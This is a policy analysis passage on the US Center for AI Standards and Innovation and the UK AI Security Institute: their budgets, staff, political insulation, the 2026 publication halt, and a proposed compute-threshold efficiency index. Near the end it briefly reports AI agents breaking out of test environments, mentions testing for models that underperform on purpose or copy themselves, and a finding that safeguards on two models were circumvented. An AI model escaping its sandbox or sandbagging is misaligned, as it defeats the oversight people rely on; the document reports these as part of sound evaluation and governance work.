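The federal government briefly had something closer to a mandate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the Commerce Department. It also told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, which could have included lowering the threshold as methods improved. The department's export-control bureau, not the AI Safety Institute, proposed the detailed reporting rule in September 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. A president can therefore create a reporting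 duty quickly by executive order, but an index that depends on the order may not survive a change of president.

No current law lets the centre issue an efficiency figure with legal effect, but NIST's encryption standards offer a model. NIST writes the standards, and a statute lets the Commerce Secretary make them compulsory for federal agencies. Congress could likewise have NIST calculate an efficiency index and use another provision to give it legal force. A drafter should avoid copying the encryption statute's political control, under which the secretary, a political appointee, issues the standards and the president may change or reject them. That is tolerable for encryption on government computers, whereas an index would decide which of the country's richest companies bear legal duties.

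### The bills in Congress

The bill that has gone furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in late June 2026. It would write the centre's present functions into law and authorise $20 million a year. It would also order a study of whether to give the centre more powers and money, and whether to move it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. The main benefit for an index would be that a secretary could no longer abolish the centre or rewrite its purpose by announcement. The centre's dealings with companies would remain voluntary.

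Obernolte himself thinks the sum is too low. At the committee's vote he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million.

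Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations that audit AI models. Every leading developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This audit requirement comes closer to helping an index than anything else in Obernolte's two bills, because auditors inside each company could check its records of training computation. The statute would have to require those checks and allow auditors to pass the results to the centre.

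The larger draft would also override state AI laws. Most Democrats found that clause too broad, and by July it had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately. The American compute thresholds are in state laws, so if Congress overrode those laws without setting a federal threshold, the centre would have more money but no threshold to index.

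A rival Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines the models it covers as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and would require their developers to supply information on request. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would give the work to the Department of Energy instead of the centre. Some House members have also discussed moving the centre itself to Energy, or to the departments of War or State. Of the three, Energy has the clearest advantage for this work because it runs large supercomputers that could be used for retraining experiments.

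Neither Transformer nor FedScoop reports any provision in Obernolte's two bills on measuring training computation or algorithmic efficiency. The study in H.R. 9363 would be the natural place to raise these topics, but this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must start again.

### Ten, fifteen or a hundred million dollars

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they describe different things. The $10 million a year that the Associated Press and FedScoop report is what Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026, and FedScoop found the same amount in each of the two previous years. IFP's $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. The $100 million figure is what Obernolte believes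 the work will eventually require.

| Yearly amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus one year's share of the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Sum authorised in H.R. 9363 | FedScoop |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of every relevant task in the AI Action Plan | IFP |
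| $100 million | Sum in the draft Great American AI Act | Transformer |

The centre has received only the money in the first two rows. An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a set amount, but a separate appropriation must then provide the money. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, so the centre now needs $15 million in appropriations to continue at its current level. The president's request of $27 million includes $16 million for expansion, part of it for assessing AI progress in the United States and abroad, a category broad enough to cover early work on an index.

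Even IFP's generous budget would not pay for the full retraining programme costed earlier. IFP sets computing at 8% of the money for staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million. That would pay for the $4.4 million set of small experiments if the centre used its computers for almost nothing else, but not for the pair of runs at 10^25 FLOP. IFP also assigns few people to measuring general ability, because it says industry already does this well. That is reasonable for a centre that looks for national-security risks, but a custodian could not leave this measurement to the companies whose thresholds depend on it.

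IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund NIST's work. Such funding is harmless enough for fellowships and joint research, but funding an index this way would break one of the conditions of political insulation, because companies the centre measured could become its donors.

### How many people, and of what kind

Neither of NIST's pages about the centre gives a headcount, but the budget sets a rough limit. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, the centre could employ about 43 people if it spent its entire $15 million on staff, or about 29 if it spent $10 million. The real number of employees is probably lower, because computing and contractors also cost money, but staff on loan from other agencies and guest researchers would add to the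 total. Transformer calls the centre small and reports that its British counterpart has more than three times its staff.

Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The departures that can be dated are those of two directors. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, and the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days into the job.

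In December 2025, NIST's recruiting page listed software engineers, AI research engineers and scientists, experts in hacking and biology, and researchers experienced in measurement. The centre therefore has, or is looking for, the testers and statisticians among the two dozen specialists that a custodian would need. The page did not list auditors who can read a data centre's job records. The centre may have research engineers who have trained large models, but it has no programme to keep them in practice.

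Pay is a further obstacle. The top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, well below what research engineers earn at leading companies, though NIST can exceed the scale for a few senior scientists. Hiring the two dozen at IFP's standard cost would come to $8.4 million a year, more than half of the centre's recent budget. Paying them the salaries assumed earlier, with IFP's allowance for benefits and overheads, would cost about $11.5 million a year, more than the centre's whole appropriation.

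Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in private companies, and that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short postings work well for testing, since researchers arrive with current knowledge and leave before it is out of date. They work less well for auditing, because an official who expects to return to OpenAI or Google in two years has a reason to avoid antagonizing that company, and a rival that lost an appeal would point out this conflict of interest.

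### What the centre has shown it can measure

The centre's published evaluations show that it can compare models' abilities, which is one half of an efficiency calculation. In November 2025 its staff tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, found that this Chinese model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older than GLM-5.2.

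An efficiency index compares pairs of models with equal ability, but the centre would also need to know how much computation was used to train each model, and it would have to check whether Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from a larger one. It can test the abilities of a downloadable model without anyone's permission, but it cannot work out from the download how much computation the developer used.

The summary that NIST (2026) released on 17 July, after the June halt to the centre's public reports, includes a chart of the best American and Chinese models over time. It places them on a single scale of ability, with 95% confidence intervals. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so where one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points better would solve about 91% of them. The formula for retraining experiments would carry over to this scale, in powers of ten:

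E = 10^(Δ / s)

Δ is the points gained from better methods, and s is the points gained from a tenfold increase in computation. If methods add 156 points in a year and s is 200, efficiency has risen sixfold. The rise is elevenfold if s is 150 and about fourfold if s is 250. The chart does not show s, so the centre would need companies' training records or its own training runs to find it.

The length of the test also limits its precision. With 600 questions and a model that answers half of them correctly, chance alone leaves the score uncertain by about four percentage points either way, or roughly 28 points on the centre's scale. For the difference between two such models, the uncertainty is about 40 points. The scale assigns 200 points to each tenfold increase in computation, so an estimated sixfold gain could be anything from about fourfold to ninefold. Four times as many questions would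 halve the uncertainty in points. Unlike the missing training records, this problem can be solved with money and time alone.

The centre has started to share the work of building long, secret tests with industry. Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI, signed a cooperative research agreement with the centre in February 2025. The first product, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They also usually answered questions that they had flagged as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and an index would need the same precaution. But Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a developer that objected to an index built on Scale's tests could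 easily point to that stake.

The centre's record on closed American models is harder to judge from outside, and the public can learn little about its work from the companies it tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the US centre. This is weak evidence about the centre's skill, because companies decide what goes into those documents and the centre may have reported problems privately.

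The centre is more open about its methods. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The guide covers "uplift" studies, which measure how much AI help improves a person's performance on a task. It does not deal with training computation, but publishing a draft for comment would also suit an efficiency index well. Developers could argue about the choice of benchmarks or the treatment of distilled models before anyone knew which side of the threshold they would fall on.

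## The 2026 halt to the US centre's public reports and its move under White House direction

The November guide dealt with methods, but press accounts from June onwards describe White House officials deciding whether the centre could publish findings about particular models. The centre also lost two directors in 2026, and its senior staff reportedly began answering to the White House. Together, these events are the best available evidence on how well the centre is insulated from politics. Many of the details come from unnamed officials, and some of these details conflict with the government's on-the-record statements.

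### Four days in April

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as director on Monday 20 April. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post account based on anonymous sources and relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

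The Commerce Department gave a different account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman announced Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, as the next director. In both accounts Burns lost the job within days, but they differ on who removed him.

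Either way, removing Burns required no legal grounds. Congress never created the directorship, so the post has no fixed term and no statutory protection of its own against removal. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have modest protection, because the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025 without that notice, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who sued. A similar rule might not have kept Burns in the post, but it would have required the government to give written reasons.

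The reported reason for the removal should worry a custodian more than the removal itself. Nearly everyone who knows how to train large models learned it at a handful of companies. If a past job at one of them disqualifies a candidate whenever that company is in a dispute with the government, the custodian will have even fewer people to hire from, and its staff will come disproportionately from that company's competitors.

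### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an order on testing frontier models on 21 May, but postponed it hours beforehand. CyberScoop reported that the draft gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the draft and the order Trump signed on 2 June. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the people the lead agencies must consult.

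Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for testing how well models can hack. They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention the centre, and although it gives Commerce a say in the overall design through NIST's director, it does not list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult on which models are covered.

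CISA, one of the lead agencies, was poorly equipped for the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money. It adds that because the order is voluntary, it will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

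The president cited only his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, which was enough because no statute required the centre to test frontier models. If one had, he could still have asked the NSA to run its own tests, but he could not have ended the centre's duty by order.

The order also created a federal threshold that a compute index could not adjust, because it depends on a model's hacking ability rather than compute. A developer can ask the government which side of the threshold its model falls on, but the public and the developer's competitors cannot check the answer. If Congress later attached legal duties to the designation, the NSA would in effect become the certifier, using a secret method.

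### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The Journal's unnamed sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The centre would continue testing for the government's own use. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

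The order says nothing about stopping publication, so the halt rested on an instruction that no one has made public. Cairncross's authority to give it is unclear, because his office advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across agencies but does not run NIST. A possible explanation emerged in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that, according to a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, the two White House officials had a share in running the centre from about April, before the order and the halt.

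CAISI still published some assessments during the halt. It released one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story. A joint report with the British institute on another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July, a week after the model came out. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 attempts on real software flaws, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The report's text gives results for those American models only as a group.

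Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", which left the choice to officials.

Selective publication could harm an index more than publishing nothing, because it is harder to notice. The largest efficiency gains probably come from the leading American developers, whose individual results the centre had stopped reporting. An index based only on what the centre could still publish would mostly track Chinese models.

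### The letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published the letter four days later. Budd (2026) did not dispute the NSA's role, praised its expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. He argued for publication on the grounds that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe models. He asked the two men to let the centre continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

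No public reply has surfaced. No official has linked the two July reports to Budd's letter, though they might look like a partial concession because they did what he had praised.

Khanna (2026) was blunter in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for each removal of a director, for deleting the web page on testing agreements, and for blocking the reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. No public answer to this letter has surfaced either, and neither letter could compel one. A committee can issue a subpoena, but Khanna's party was in the minority.

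### An empty post and a new reporting line

Fall left in July, after three months. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, and that sources told Axios he had resigned. Khanna's letter, relying on press reports, says that the White House ousted him. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* quotes an official as saying the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", but the department's April announcement introduced Fall as the next director and did not mention that the appointment was temporary.

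NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only at the end of June, became acting head of the centre. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), officials expected to name a successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later there was still none. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill a job that needs the Senate's approval, but the centre's directorship doesn't need it, so the vacancy can last indefinitely. A statute can make a named career official responsible for signing the index, so that a vacancy in the directorship does not delay a figure.

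In October, The Information reported a change that went further than co-management. A White House official said three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. Reuters could not reach the White House or the department for comment. Trump was reorganising AI policy at the time. He had just named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar, and had announced a new body, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

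On 8 November the Associated Press also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The two accounts are consistent, but no named official has confirmed either.

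A department may lend employees to the White House, and an informal request to report there requires no legal document, which makes it very difficult to challenge. Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help insulate it from politics. A law would protect the centre from abolition, but the White House could still informally ask Raman to report to it. A better rule would forbid anyone outside the technical team to approve or delay the figure, whoever the team reports to.

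### The case for White House control

There are good reasons to withhold some test results. Mitchell notes that Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Attackers could use a public report on such a model to learn which safeguards fail before the developer has repaired them. There is also a defensible reason to treat Chinese models differently. Kimi K3's developer planned to make the model freely downloadable by 27 July, so anyone would soon be able to test it, and American users benefited from a warning.

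These reasons apply much less to an index. Knowing that a given ability now takes a ninth of the computation it once did would not help a hacker. OpenAI and Anthropic already gave rivals a rough view of American progress by publishing loss curves in November and December 2026, although those curves do not separate better methods from larger training runs. This weakens the argument an official could make that an index would show China how fast American methods are improving. The sensitive part is the data that companies hand over, which a custodian can protect while still publishing the index.

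Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a security reason is genuine or merely convenient. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed testing framework. The parties reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

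The other argument for White House control, which some people made to the Associated Press, is that a place closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre had not gained influence by being further away. When the government imposed export controls on Mythos and its sibling model Fable in the summer, the centre seems to have tested a model days before the model went offline, but Transformer concluded that those tests had little effect. The decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among the chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. On funding, FedScoop reported that Kratsios, one of the centre's reported supervisors, told the House in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", but by November its annual allocation had not risen.

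The argument from influence applies well to a body that gives advice, since an adviser is useless if nobody consults it, but the same argument counts against a body that certifies a number. The companies that would gain or lose from an index already lobby the officials who would supervise it, and some of their executives can reach the president directly.

### One missing quarter

Suppose Congress had passed a law two years ago that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to be divided by an efficiency index that the centre certifies every quarter. Efficiency has since grown sixfold a year, so the index stands at 36 and the threshold at 2.8 x 10^24 FLOP. The next index figure should be 56, which would lower the threshold to 1.8 x 10^24 FLOP, but an official tells the centre to withhold it. The threshold on the day training starts determines whether a model has duties under the law, and the effect of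 the missing figure depends on the statute.

| If the figure is missing, the statute provides that | Threshold for the quarter (FLOP) | New training runs that wrongly escape |
|---|---|---|
| The last certified figure stays in force | 2.8 x 10^24 | 1.8 x 10^24 to 2.8 x 10^24 |
| The starting threshold returns | 10^26 | 1.8 x 10^24 to 10^26 |
| The index keeps rising at its last certified rate | 1.8 x 10^24 | None |
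| The index rises at a fixed rate of threefold a year | 2.1 x 10^24 | 1.8 x 10^24 to 2.1 x 10^24 |

Under the first provision, the threshold freezes. Developers of models already covered must still report serious incidents and guard against theft. But a developer that starts a run of 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP in the missing quarter never has to notify the government, evaluate the model or do anything else the law requires, even after the centre resumes publication, because the law goes by the run's starting date. If the next figure is published on time, the index jumps from 36 to 88 and the threshold falls by 59% in one step, instead of the two 36% steps developers had expected. After a full year without publication, the threshold would be six times too high.

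The second provision is worse, and a legislature could enact it by accident. If the statute defines a covered model by the index "certified for the quarter in which training began", a quarter without a certificate has no threshold. A court might fall back on the original 10^26 FLOP. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so they would have been exempt if their training had begun in such a quarter. The court might equally hold that developers have no duties for new runs until the centre certifies a figure.

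The centre could also calculate the figure and give it only to officials, much as it reportedly continued testing models after June. Federal law generally bars an agency from penalising anyone under a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of the rule. The government could therefore tell one developer about the lower threshold and enforce it against that company, while a competitor that had heard nothing stayed exempt. The voluntary framework in the June order already works through similar private conversations.

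If a law required publication by a fixed date, courts could order the agency to publish. No law required the centre to publish its evaluations, so nobody could have sued on that ground in June. But a lawsuit is slow compared with a quarterly publication schedule. Protect Democracy still lacked the key documents about two months after it sued. If the index had been due on 1 July 2026, in the middle of the halt, the quarter could easily have ended before a judge ruled.

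The automatic increases in the last two rows of the table work without a judge and reduce the reward for interfering, because an official who wants a slow index gains nothing by suppressing a figure if the threshold falls anyway. The default rate needs care, because one slower than the true rate rewards those who want a high threshold, and a faster one rewards those who want a low threshold. The last certified rate is the hardest to exploit, although an official who expects the next figure to show faster progress would still have a reason to suppress it. That rate also becomes less reliable with every quarter without a measurement, and after a year or so a developer just over the threshold could reasonably argue in court that the number no longer measured anything.

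## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has several times the budget and staff of the US centre, and nobody has reported that it was told to stop publishing, as happened in Washington. But its legal position is no stronger. No statute establishes it, companies give it their models voluntarily, and Britain has no compute threshold for an index to adjust.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, gave it £100 million and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. That November, at a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

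The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but his department said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Kyle announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic at the same time. Ministers could also remove an efficiency index from the institute's work by announcement, as they did with these two subjects.

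Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, puts AISI under a new unit at Number 10. The two accounts are close, because the fact sheet describes that unit, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as housing Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its home.

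AISI now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI and was in the post by early September. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director before them.

### Staff, money and computing

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its website also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams but does not give a total headcount. The institute's budget is £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, nearly six times what the US centre had in 2025 and 2026.

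AISI can also pay more than the normal civil service rate. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, and about half of the top salary was a special allowance for technical talent. The maximum, about $190,000, is close to the $200,000 assumed earlier for a custodian's statisticians and auditors, but less than half of the $400,000 assumed for people who have trained large models. AISI has still recruited such people. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

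A custodian's two dozen specialists would be less than a quarter of AISI's technical staff. AISI already has people who build tests, run them and look for models that underperform on purpose. Its published research areas do not include large-scale pretraining or inspecting data-centre records, so it would have to hire or retrain staff for both. The government has shown some interest in the inspection work. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised support for "AI verification", which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems, but left the details for later.

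AISI's largest advantage over the US centre is in computing power. It has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, and to a planned exascale machine, a combined investment of over £1.5 billion. The largest machine in the Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class. At the speed assumed earlier, the set of small retraining experiments would occupy all of it for about 11 days, and the pair of runs at 10^25 FLOP for about 12 weeks. Universities and companies also use Isambard-AI, so AISI could not expect exclusive use for 12 weeks, but it could probably run the small experiments without asking the Treasury for more money.

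The UK government has announced a Centre for AI Measurement, which will develop tools for checking AI systems, according to a ministerial answer by Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Centre might also want to certify compute-threshold indices, so a statute would have to specify whether it or AISI is responsible for an index.

### What AISI measures

The AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies by April 2026. AISI tests how much models help with cyberattacks, how easily users can get around safeguards, and whether models could copy themselves or manipulate people. It also publishes much of its testing software, including Inspect, a widely used tool for running evaluations. This would help a custodian, because a developer could rerun a disputed test with the same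 code.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarized two years of results. Models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. AISI also measured the length of tasks that models could complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. For cyber tasks, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months.

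In May 2026 AISI published an estimate of faster growth. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models were well above that trend, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan, 2026). Doubling every five months means 5.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.8-fold for doubling every eight months.

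Either number could be mistaken for the growth rate of an efficiency index. The older one matches the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for text prediction, where the computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months. The match is a coincidence, because AISI measured how many hours of human work a model can do. As with the companies' loss curves, larger training runs may account for part of the rise in AISI's figures, and an index should count only the part that comes from better methods.

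A simple model makes it possible to see how much is missing. Suppose that task length h depends on training computation C and the efficiency index E:

h ∝ (C × E)^β

The exponent β says how strongly task length responds to effective compute. If β is 1, doubling the computation doubles the task length. If β is 0.5, the computation has to quadruple to have the same effect. Writing g for the factor by which each quantity grows in a year, the model gives

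g_E = g_h^(1/β) / g_C

AISI's May estimate puts g_h at 5.3. Heim and Koessler's estimate that training computation grows fourfold a year can stand in for g_C. The table applies the result to a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| β | Effect of doubling the computation on task length | Implied yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises 100% | 1.3 | 5.7 x 10^25 |
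| 0.6 | rises 52% | 4 | 6.3 x 10^24 |
| 0.5 | rises 41% | 7 | 2.1 x 10^24 |
| 0.4 | rises 32% | 16 | 3.9 x 10^23 |

One AISI finding is therefore compatible with thresholds that differ by a factor of almost 150. The second row would show a sixteenfold gain instead of a fourfold one if training runs had not grown at all, which is conceivable now that Anthropic keeps most of its models under 10^26 FLOP.

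To turn its trend into an index, AISI would therefore need every model's training computation and a measured β, which plays the same role as the slope k in the retraining experiments. Longer attempts at a task tend to succeed more often, so AISI would also have to fix how much computation a model may use during the test. It would have to keep old models available too, because it would need to run any new set of tasks on the base-year models before the scores were comparable.

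AISI's work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, is closer to what an index requires because it pairs models of equal ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The US centre had separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind an Anthropic model on hacking, so the two government laboratories broadly agree on which models are equally able. Like the US centre, AISI would need both models' training computation to turn the gap in months into an efficiency ratio.

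AISI was right to shorten its estimated doubling time from eight months to five when it had better data, but the same revision in a certified index could change developers' legal duties. If a law had treated the two doubling times as efficiency growth, the threshold after two years would have been 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP under the first and 3.6 x 10^24 under the second. The revision would have imposed new duties on any developer between those thresholds.

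### Access by consent

AISI tests models before release with companies' permission. It says its collaborations also give it privileged access to companies' development methods, and it has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. None of these arrangements obliges a company to hand over records of training computation or to keep cooperating.

In 2024 a committee of MPs urged the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit models for testing before release, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a House of Lords exchange on 16 June 2026 in which a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.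 The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

A developer could distort an index by quietly withholding its data. Suppose the index is the least computation any developer needed to reach a set ability in the base year, divided by the least any developer needs now. The base-year figure was 10^26 FLOP, the most efficient developer now needs 10^25, and the next best needs 2 x 10^25. If both supply data, the index is 10, and a legal threshold set at 10^26 FLOP divided by the index is 10^25. If the most efficient developer stops supplying data, the index falls to 5 and the threshold doubles to 2 x 10^25. That developer could then train a model with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP and have no duties. Under a voluntary system, the most efficient developer therefore has the strongest reason to withhold its data, even though the index depends on them most.

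Foreign governments can also interrupt access. On 7 July the Commons science committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British statute could compel a company that does business in Britain to provide access, but it could not make the US government lift an export control.

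Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, made a similar commitment. Rough found in October 2026 that no such bill had followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power by then.

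By 2026 ministers were arguing that a general AI law was unnecessary. In the April answer, Narayan said most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulator of whatever sector uses them. A compute threshold instead places duties on a developer before anyone has used the model. In a Lords debate on 4 June about a proposed AI Regulation Bill, the government pointed to its planned "regulating for growth" bill, which would let businesses test products under relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

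The government's tone changed over the summer, when AI agents at several organisations broke out of test environments or reached real systems. In a letter to MPs on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also recalled that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors, because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has over a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

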